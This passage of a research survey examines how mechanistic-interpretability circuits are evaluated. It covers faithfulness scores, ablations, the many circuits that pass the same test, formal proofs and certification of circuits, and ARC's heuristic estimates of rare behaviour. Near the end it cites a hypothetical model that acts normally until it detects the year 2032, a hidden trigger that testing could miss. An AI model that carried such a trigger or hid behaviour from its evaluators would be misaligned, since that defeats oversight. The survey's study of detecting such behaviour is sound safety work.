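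Random sampling can also guarantee something about rare cases, as long as they aren't too rare. With 1,049 independent pairs, there is a 95% chance that the 99.5th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. The same method needs about 31,000 pairs to bound the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence. But no sample gives a bound on the maximum. Hadad and colleagues define a circuit that must stay within a fixed tolerance of the model on every input in a continuous domain, and showing that a circuit does this takes a proof.

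A model's own mistakes are especially easy to miss because they are rare. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues checked how often the 26-head IOI circuit chooses the same name as GPT-2 Small, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. The table's third row uses replacement values that an algorithm tuned to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's.

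| Replacement values | Faithfulness score | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resampled | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Tuned constants | 0.906 | About 100% | 10.0% |

The ablation with the lowest faithfulness score reproduced the most errors. This can happen because the model rarely makes mistakes. On one set of 26,000 prompts, it made only 225 errors, too few to have much effect on an average. A circuit that always chose the right name would match the model on nearly every prompt but reproduce none of its errors.

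When the model makes a mistake, its preference for the wrong answer is often slight, so small differences between the circuit and the model may be enough to change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers for which the model's preference was equally slight. This narrowed the gap for several circuits on multiple-choice science questions, but the IOI circuits still did worse on errors.

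They then added some of the heads that the original study had left out of the circuit, each at particular positions. With 63 such additions, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced on new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, and agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Much of what makes GPT-2 Small choose the wrong name therefore happens outside the circuit that explains how it chooses the right one. This is a problem for anyone checking whether a model ever does something unsafe, because they need to explain the rare violations.

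### Current benchmarks and search methods

Researchers now mostly use algorithms to find circuits, and the algorithms use faithfulness scores to select which connections to keep. The choices behind a score therefore affect which circuits researchers find, as well as how they judge them.

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares methods for finding circuits instead of single circuits. Each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and the benchmark plots their faithfulness against their size. A larger area under this curve means the circuits do the task better, while a smaller area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1 means they behave more like the model. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size would get a high score of 1.2 on the first measure, but an error of 0.2 on the second, where 0 is perfect. Mueller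 and colleagues introduced both measures because earlier studies had used the word "faithfulness" for both goals.

The best method overall was EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect instead of ablating the edges one at a time. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, its error on the second measure was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. A simpler version, EAP, also got 0.03 when it searched with activations from counterfactual prompts, but 0.29 when it searched with average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected such an advantage because the benchmark also tests circuits with counterfactual prompts. A method can therefore score much better by using the same ablation as the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which combining several methods worked particularly well.

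Khadka used reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove edges from GPT-2 Small. The agent earns more reward for smaller circuits but incurs a heavy penalty if the KL-based score falls below a target. After training on twelve behaviors, it found circuits for seven others without further training, with scores from 0.83 to almost 1. Because an agent might exploit the score rather than find a real mechanism, Khadka also checked that the behavior collapses without the circuit and that random circuits of the same size fail.

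But the wrong circuit can get the better score even without any search. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to see whether the one with the better KL score also matched the model's answers more often on new prompts. They used four search methods on four language-model tasks, though for one task, choosing a later year, they counted acceptable answers instead of matches with the model. Under resample ablation, the worse circuit had the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the search method. The losses were usually small, averaging one or two percentage points. Since the comparison of answers also used resample ablation, some of these reversals may just reflect the difference between matching all the probabilities and matching the top answer.

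Changing the ablation made a larger difference. For the task of choosing a later year, Geng and colleagues also made circuits by randomly editing a published one. The worse of two such circuits scored higher in 4.4% of pairs under resample ablation and in 53.4% under zero ablation, which is no better than chance. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the higher-scoring circuit gave an acceptable year about 26 percentage points less often on average.

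Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to "context distortion". The parts of the model that a researcher keeps still receive signals from the ablated parts, and may respond to these replacement signals in ways that never occur in a normal run. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the wrong preference in 96 of 100 selected cases, and in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. The researchers tried up to 50 random sets of signals per case, so a high success rate isn't surprising, although each successful set also had to work on new prompts.

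A circuit could score 1 on faithfulness even if the model does not depend on it, because other components can take over when the circuit is missing. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds a measure called "kill", which is how much performance the model loses when the circuit is ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a similar test called completeness.

### Why "the IOI task" is not a target property

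Researchers often write that a circuit performs "the IOI task", but they can define that task differently. Zhang and colleagues define a task as a distribution of prompts, a rule for the correct answer and a measure of success, all of which can vary between studies. GPT-2 Small's success rate on IOI, for example, was 99.3% in the original study but 92% under the stricter measure that Mueller and colleagues use.

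The prompts also affect whether a circuit still works. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of IOI, such as prompts with three people instead of two or sentences in the passive voice. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Both circuits in a pair worked on each other's prompts in none of the seven pairs in GPT-2 Small, and in only 3 of 21 pairs across three models.

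A high score also doesn't show that the prompts share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in an 8-billion-parameter model. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, so the two tasks evidently rely on different mechanisms. If someone had labeled the mixed dataset as one task, they could not have detected the mistake from the combined circuit's score.

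A faithfulness score therefore depends on the prompt distribution, the six ablation choices, the source of the replacement values, and a formula that includes a baseline and an order of averaging. In the index, these determine the input domain, the permitted interventions and how to measure error. They don't yet include a target property, because a target property must be true or false, and a distribution and a metric only produce a number.

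To get a target property, someone has to add a threshold and specify how many of the prompts must meet it. The IOI task allows many such statements, including these three about the original sentences:

- The average logit difference is at least 3.
- The right name ranks above the other name in at least 99% of sentences.
- The right name ranks above the other name in every sentence.

GPT-2 Small has the first two properties but not the third. The circuit's score of 87% fits the first best, since the circuit's average of 3.10 is also above 3. But computing the score required running the full model on the same sentences, which already showed that the model's average was 3.56. The score doesn't show whether the model has the second property, because an average of 3.10 is compatible with many different error rates. The circuit is a poor guide to the exceptions to the third property, since under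 mean ablation it reproduces only about one in seven of them.

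## With the behavior and the test fixed, is there only one explanation?

Even if researchers settle all of these choices in advance, including the ablation and the threshold, several circuits may pass the test, and they may suggest different mechanisms. This can happen even if a circuit has to match the network exactly on every input.

### Sixteen exact circuits in six nodes

Hadad and colleagues give an example that is small enough to check by hand. The network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has six nodes:

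- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The output is the XOR of all six nodes. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ ⊕ x₂, so the network outputs x₂.

A circuit passes the test if, with every node outside it set to 0, its output matches the full network's on all four inputs. {v₁} passes because v₁ equals x₂. {v₂, v₄} passes because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. {v₁, v₂, v₃} passes because v₂ and v₃ cancel. In total, 16 of the 64 possible sets of nodes pass. Someone who found {v₁} would think the network copies x₂ and doesn't use x₁, while someone who found {v₂, v₄} would think it combines x₁ with x₂ and then cancels x₁ out.

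Two other common tests don't separate these circuits either. If a circuit always outputs x₂, the XOR of the remaining nodes is always 0. Ablating the circuit therefore makes the output 0 on every input, so each of the 16 circuits looks necessary as well as sufficient. Replacing zero ablation of the remaining nodes with resample ablation makes no difference, because their values XOR to 0 on every input.

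Researchers usually prefer small circuits, but Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Each applies only to circuits that pass the test.

| Kind of minimality | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some node makes the circuit fail | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node makes it fail | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it passes | {v₂, v₄} |
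| Cardinally minimal | No circuit in the network with fewer nodes passes | {v₁} |

A common search method starts with the whole network and removes one node at a time, as long as the circuit still passes. Here it can remove only v₆, so it stops at {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, whatever order it tries. That circuit is locally minimal, although {v₁} alone also passes. Hadad and colleagues prove that the method always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding nodes to a passing circuit never makes it fail. That condition doesn't hold here, since adding v₂ to {v₁} makes it fail.

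Subset minimality would still leave five candidates: {v₁} and the four pairs that combine a copy of x₁ with a copy of x₁ ⊕ x₂. Cardinal minimality leaves only {v₁} in this network, but it can leave several circuits in others. For example, if a network outputs the XOR of three copies of x₂, each copy is a cardinally minimal circuit by itself.

### Counting every explanation

Hadad and colleagues designed their network to contain these alternatives. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for them in networks trained to compute logic gates such as XOR. The networks were small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations, each consisting of an algorithm and its location in the network.

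Researchers can search for the circuit first or the algorithm first. In the circuit-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues ran each possible circuit on its own and kept those that answered every test input correctly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, accepting an interpretation only if the neuron's activations always matched the gate's value. In the algorithm-first strategy, they started with a formula for XOR and searched for neurons that behaved like its intermediate gates, accepting only matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

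One XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons contained 85 perfect circuits, averaging 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. For the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues counted 56 ways to write XOR at the depth they allowed. They tried only two and found perfect matches for both, for a total of 159 mappings. The theorem that any algorithm can fit any network depends on elaborate alignment maps, but these searches used simple ones, such as treating one range of a neuron's activation as 0 and another as 1.

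As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 perfect circuits.

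These totals overstate the number of substantially different explanations, because two explanations count separately even if they differ in only one gate or neuron. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left less spare capacity for alternatives. Language models perform a huge variety of tasks, so we might hope to find fewer alternative explanations for them.

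### Alternatives in language models

The evidence so far gives little support for a single explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a search that penalizes a new circuit for reusing connections from an earlier one. For the IOI task in GPT-2, the search found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, only 96 of which were shared. Both circuits ranked the right name above the other every time. Removing either one reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance, so each appeared to be necessary. Twenty such circuits, with an average accuracy above 99%, had only 11 connections in common.

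The circuits differed less when the target property was more demanding. With another search method, circuits that only had to choose the right name overlapped by as little as 6.4%. When circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%, so more than one circuit still met the requirement.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that many such mechanisms are active when the model runs normally. The tests don't establish this. Each of the two circuits ran with about 96% of the model's connections set to zero, so context distortion may have affected the results.

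*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) avoided this problem by changing only a few neurons and leaving the rest of the model running. The interpretability company Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Following up on this result, Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires and whether different neurons could produce it.

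One of the test questions was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about who the main character is. The answer counted as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. The last column shows how often two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer.

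| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest flipping subset, *Lion King* question | Flipped questions with two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Twelve randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer. In 8 of the 28 flipped questions, a single neuron from the selected group was enough.

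Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, and for 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results, but the pattern is to be expected because the neurons' effects roughly added up. If 12 neurons together push the model much further than is needed to flip its answer, a few of them may be enough, and so may a few others. Finding two subsets that can each change an answer therefore doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms that can each produce it.

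Yavuz also found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The neurons helped the model answer, but there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

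### When do two explanations count as the same?

Some alternatives may describe the same mechanism in different terms. A thermostat works the same way whether we describe it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) makes a similar point about hidden causal factors. Researchers observe these factors only through their effects, so without further assumptions they can't tell a factor from a re-coded version of it.

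Different lists of connections can also describe the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for their copying task, using words of different frequencies. In the largest model, two circuits for words of similar frequency shared only 38.5% of their connections on average, hardly more than the 36.6% for words of different frequencies. Connections that appeared only in circuits for one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore found no reliable evidence that the models copy rare and common words differently. Their tests did detect a real difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules.

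Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a general definition in which two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list every such model, so they use a sample. They make variants of the first model by altering parts outside its circuit, then check whether the first model's activations are closer to each variant's than to the second model's. They then swap the two models and repeat the test. If the variants are nearly always closer, the score is close to 0 and the two models probably use different algorithms. If the variants are closer about half the time, the score is close to 1.

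Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected broad similarities. On IOI, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. But to make variants of these models, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to tell which parts lay outside the IOI circuit. If many circuits pass the test, choosing a different one might produce different variants and a different score.

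Even in a simple arithmetic task, researchers have disagreed about whether two accounts describe one algorithm. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by, say, 59. In both accounts, the network represents each number as a point on a circle. In the "clock" account, it adds the two angles. In the "pizza" account, it adds the two points as vectors, and the length of the result depends on how far apart the numbers are. Both methods can give the right answer, but only the pizza method implies that the logits depend on the difference between the numbers.

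Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined a published network of each kind, found the pattern expected from vector addition in both, and concluded that the two networks use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both as using one algorithm at a more abstract level, but acknowledges low-level differences. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the formula for either account explains 81% of the variance in artificial outputs generated from the other, so a good fit doesn't show which is correct. Measuring whether the right answer's logit depends on the difference between the numbers is more informative.

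### Does it matter which explanation we choose?

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their own results, which is that if an explanation is good enough for its purpose, it may not matter that other explanations are too. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations involve different entities but give the same predictions.

For some purposes this reply is right. Suppose the inputs to the six-node network are bits and the target property is "whenever x₂ is 1, the output is 1". Each of the 16 circuits matches the network on all four inputs, so a safety engineer can use any of them to prove the property. If she only needs that proof, she has no reason to choose between {v₁} and {v₂, v₄}.

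The choice of circuit matters if the engineer wants to predict what happens when someone changes a node. If {v₁} were the whole mechanism, flipping v₂ from 0 to 1 would have no effect. If {v₂, v₄} were the whole mechanism, the flip would change the output, as it does in the actual network. But flipping v₁ also changes the output, which {v₁} predicts correctly and {v₂, v₄} does not. Although both circuits passed the same exact test, neither fully describes how the network responds to changes in its nodes.

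New inputs can also distinguish the two circuits. Hadad and colleagues point out that ReLU neurons can compute the XOR of two bits as |a − b|, as the first layer of the network that compares pairs does. A network built this way also accepts numbers between 0 and 1. If it combines the nodes in order from v₁ to v₆, it gives the following outputs.

| x₁ | x₂ | {v₁} | {v₂, v₄} | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
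| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The property fails when x₁ is 0.5. An engineer who trusted {v₁}, the smallest circuit, would have expected it to hold. The circuit {v₂, v₄} gives the right output when x₁ is 0.5, but not when x₁ is 0.9.

Something similar happened with the copying circuits. In the largest Pythia model, circuits extracted with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer words, although the model itself was at least 92.9% accurate. Circuits extracted with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on the more common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. Even if all these circuits reflect one computation, they don't predict the model's behavior equally well.

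Adding interventions or inputs to the index can rule out some of the alternatives, but it may also rule out every small circuit. In the six-node network with bits as inputs, flipping any single node flips the output. If the index includes all these flips, only the circuit with all six nodes predicts every result. A short explanation is still possible, such as "the output flips whenever any one of the six nodes flips", but researchers couldn't find it by deleting nodes.

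## Can a mechanistic explanation be proved over a whole input domain?

The engineer who trusted {v₁} had checked it only on inputs of 0 and 1, and it failed at 0.5. More tests would have helped her, but a proof can cover every number between 0 and 1, which no set of tests can do. Researchers have begun to attach proofs and other guarantees to mechanistic explanations, though the guarantees vary widely.

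### Stacking a network with its circuit

Hadad and colleagues call a circuit *input-robust* if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's output on every input in a continuous domain when everything outside the circuit is replaced with fixed values. In the merging example, h₁ = x, h₂ = 2x and the output is 3x for x between 0 and 1. A circuit that keeps only h₂ and replaces h₁ with its average, 0.5, outputs 2x + 0.5. Its error is |x − 0.5|, which is at most 0.5, so the circuit is input-robust for δ = 0.5 but not for δ = 0.4. A researcher who tested only x = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 would see no error above 0.2.

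A circuit is *patching-robust* if its output on chosen reference inputs stays within δ of the network's when the discarded parts are set to any values that some input in the domain produces. In the example, h₁ can have any value from 0 to 1. At x = 0.5, the network outputs 1.5 and the circuit outputs between 1 and 2, so the error is at most 0.5. At x = 1, the network outputs 3 and the circuit can output as little as 2, so the error can reach 1. This test avoids the choice between zeros, averages and resampled values, but someone still has to choose the domain that supplies the values.

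Verifiers check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the circuit and the full network into a single network and feed both the same input. An output counts as unsafe if the circuit and the full network differ by more than δ. If the verifier proves that no permitted input leads to an unsafe output, the circuit is input-robust. For patching, the circuit and the full network get separate inputs, and the full network passes the values of the discarded parts to the circuit.

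Hadad and colleagues ran the usual one-at-a-time search on four small image networks, removing a component only if the verifier could prove that the remaining components still passed. The components were neurons for handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the others. For comparison, they repeated the search using sampled inputs instead of proofs.

| Images | Circuit size, sampling | Share input-robust, sampling | Circuit size, proof | Time, proof |
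|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Everyday objects | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Runways | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the circuits found with proofs are robust by construction. Most circuits found by sampling were not robust, although they were on average only one to three components smaller than those found with proofs. Sampling took less than a third of a second per circuit. The pattern was similar for patching. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages were patching-robust, and the proofs took from 3 to 90 minutes.

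The domains in these experiments are small neighborhoods around chosen images. Each contains infinitely many images, but they all look nearly the same, so the proofs don't show that a circuit for traffic signs works on a new photograph of a sign.

Proving both kinds of robustness together also ensures that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail, provided the patching domain includes the input domain and any mixture of values from different inputs is reachable. The search then always ends with a subset-minimal circuit, which it did not do in the XOR example.

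### Would other examples give the same circuit?

A proof about a finished circuit doesn't show that the search would have found the same circuit from slightly different examples. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method that works with any search algorithm. It deletes a random portion of the examples, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this many times. The method includes a component in the certified circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the results, excludes it if it is absent from more than τ of them, and otherwise leaves it undecided.

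The guarantee covers every dataset that someone could make by adding, removing or replacing at most r examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and p is the probability of deleting each example. The reasoning behind the formula is fairly simple. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r of the changed examples, and the search then sees the same data as before. The changes can therefore shift a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. If τ is 0.95 and p is 0.9, five changes can shift it by at most 41 percentage points, so a component with more than 95% of the votes keeps a majority. It could still fall below 95% and become undecided. Deleting only half the examples each time would give r = 0, so a useful guarantee requires running the search on small fractions of the data.

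Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and GPT-2 Small. Their certified circuit for "African crocodile" kept neurons that respond to teeth and left out an unstable one that responds to birds. On images that differed from those used in the search, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 41% fewer neurons. On language tasks, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

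Stability is different from faithfulness, however. A search algorithm that ignored its examples and always returned the same wrong circuit would be perfectly stable. The guarantee doesn't cover the improvements in accuracy, which are experimental results. The method can handle GPT-2 Small because it doesn't have to prove anything about what the network computes.

### Checking every step

An explanation usually describes a sequence of steps, and a circuit can match the network's output even if the description of its steps is wrong. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four axioms that test the steps too. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. One function translates the network's activations into the explanation's terms, and another translates back. For all but a fraction ε of inputs, each of the following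 must hold:

- **Component equivalence:** given the network's own state before a step, the explanation predicts its state after the step.
- **Prefix equivalence:** the explanation predicts the state after each step when it starts from the input and uses only its own earlier results.
- **Component replaceability:** replacing one step of the network with the explanation's version leaves the final answer unchanged.
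- **Prefix replaceability:** replacing all the steps up to some point leaves the final answer unchanged.

The prefix axioms matter because errors can accumulate. If each of 50 steps is wrong on a separate 2% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula uses up to five variables and has ten clauses of two variables each, such as "x₀ or not x₁". According to their explanation, the first layer reads the clauses. Then 34 neurons in the second layer test different assignments of true and false to the variables, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

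The account of the first layer matched on every formula in the test set. Palumbo and colleagues compared two accounts of the neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron responds if any assignment on its list makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to reduce a neuron's activity. The table shows upper limits on the error at 95% confidence.

| Account of the neurons | Wrong about which neurons are active | Wrong about the final answer |
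|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

A researcher who compared only final answers would prefer the simple lists, but checking the steps would show that they describe the neurons less accurately.

But the axioms depend on the translations, much as causal abstraction depends on alignment maps. When translating back into activations, Palumbo and colleagues set each active neuron to 2, well above their 0.5 threshold for counting it as active. Without this amplification, replacing the first two steps changed the answer for up to 24.9% of formulas with decision trees and 13.5% with simple lists.

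The definition of a match can matter even more. In a second study, of a network that adds numbers modulo 113, Palumbo and colleagues found that the explanation matched perfectly when they ignored differences that had no effect on later steps. When they compared the values in the second step after rounding to one decimal place, the explanation failed on every input.

Like interchange intervention accuracy, these checks rely on samples, so they don't prove that an explanation holds throughout a domain.

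### Using an explanation in a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the explanation to prove something about the network, and judge the explanation by how good the proof is. They don't try to prove that the explanation itself is correct.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head, no MLPs and about 8,300 parameters, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so in the sequence 49, 50, 49, 49, the number 50 gets about 53% of the attention.

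The property to prove is a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the network's accuracy. If the explanation behind the program is wrong about a particular network, the bound is low but still valid.

A good proof is short and gives a bound close to the real accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The table shows four of their 102 proof strategies.

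| Strategy | Operations (approximate) | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy relies on how the network combines information. For the sequence 12, 50, 7, 30, Gross and colleagues prove that the network is correct if it is correct on a set of simpler sequences. Each of these has 50 as its largest number, 30 as its last, and at most one other number from the original sequence. Because the order of the numbers has little effect on the network, the proof assumes the worst order each time, so it only has to cover combinations of three numbers.

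The third strategy works with only two numbers at a time, so it has to bound parts of the network separately and add up the worst cases. The resulting bound can be far too low. Suppose one part contributes 10y, where y is 0 or 1, and another contributes −10y + z, where z is between −0.1 and 0.1. The total is z, so it is never below −0.1. But the lowest values of the two parts are 0 and −10.1, which add up to a bound of −10.1. Someone who knows that the second part depends mostly on y can move its average, −10y, into the first part. The lowest values are then 0 and −0.1, which add up to the true minimum. This "mean+diff" trick doubled the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

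Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a "pessimal ablation". A proof has to assign the unexplained parts of a network the most harmful values possible, instead of zeros or averages. For example, the effect of a number's position on attention is so small that setting it to zero left the average accuracy almost unchanged (99.93%), but a proof must still account for it.

Small errors can also combine. The attention pattern is the product of several matrices, and the simple rule "larger numbers get more attention" approximates that product very well. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound was useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

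### If a property can be proved, why explain it?

Running the network on every sequence gives the proof with the best bound, and it needs no mechanistic explanation. An engineer might conclude that understanding the mechanism adds nothing once a verifier can prove a property. The 2025 paper *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes, however, that a complete trace of a network's computation on one input is a formal proof of its output, but typically a poor explanation.

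The certified circuits of Hadad and colleagues are especially open to this objection. Their verification query contains the full network and a copy of the circuit, so it is larger than a query about the network alone. A verifier that can handle this query could probably check a safety property of the network directly.

Gross and colleagues' work suggests in reply that knowing the mechanism can make a proof shorter. This matters most when the direct proof is impossible. With twenty numbers instead of four, the direct proof would require running the model on 64²⁰ sequences. The second strategy would need only about 25 times as much computation as before, because its computation grows with the square of the sequence's length.

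The evidence for this reply is mixed. Most of the savings came from the second strategy, which required only a modest understanding of the network. The third used much more of the explanation, but it saved only another factor of 16 and lowered the proven accuracy by 25 percentage points. A shorter proof also doesn't have to describe a mechanism, since merging neurons can speed up verification too.

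But at a given proof length, better explanations gave better bounds. The mean+diff trick is one example, and bounds also tended to be tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern the proof assumed. So an explanation can be useful even when a verifier could prove the property without it, and researchers can measure how useful it is by removing it from the proof. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

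### From proofs to estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the work on compact proofs but considers proofs about large networks unworkable in the long run because of the problem of combined errors. A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between a network's parts, including those nobody has reason to expect. Proving that a pattern is absent is often very hard. For example, mathematicians have not proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has found a reason to doubt it.

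ARC therefore switched to what it calls heuristic explanations, which give a best estimate on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For the digits of π, the estimate is one tenth, and it changes if someone later finds a pattern. ARC also made a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest number. It roughly follows the second proof strategy but approximates the errors instead of using the worst case, and its estimates were much closer to the real accuracy than the proven bounds were.

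ARC judges such explanations by counting "surprise" in bits. It adds the number of coincidences the explanation relies on to how surprising the behavior remains once we accept the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. With no explanation, each case is a coin flip, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three times out of four on random inputs, adds 1 bit but reduces the total to about 107. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the top half, and the last gate outputs TRUE if either half does. Checking this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. The count depends on treating AND and OR gates as equally likely beforehand, and ARC has not found a general way to choose these starting probabilities.

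By 2025, ARC had settled on a more concrete test. An explanation passes if it helps estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The estimate has to be "mechanistic", meaning it must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which the known structure suggests an average output of 0, but a hundred tested inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate 1. With 20-bit inputs, there are about a million possible inputs, so a mechanistic method would estimate 100 in a million, or 0.0001, until someone explains why the other inputs should also give 1.

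This test has a loophole, because an "explanation" could be nothing more than the right number. ARC closes it by requiring the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, so the explanation has to cover more than the one quantity being estimated.

ARC's main interest is in rare catastrophes. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests in earlier years might never trigger the change. *Competing with sampling* illustrates how structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating these probabilities separately takes about three million samples in total. If the conditions are independent, multiplying the estimates gives the probability of the catastrophe, 10⁻¹⁸, whereas observing the catastrophe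 itself would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But if the conditions always occur together, the real probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proven upper bound, even a loose one, cannot be lower than the real probability.

### Estimating without samples

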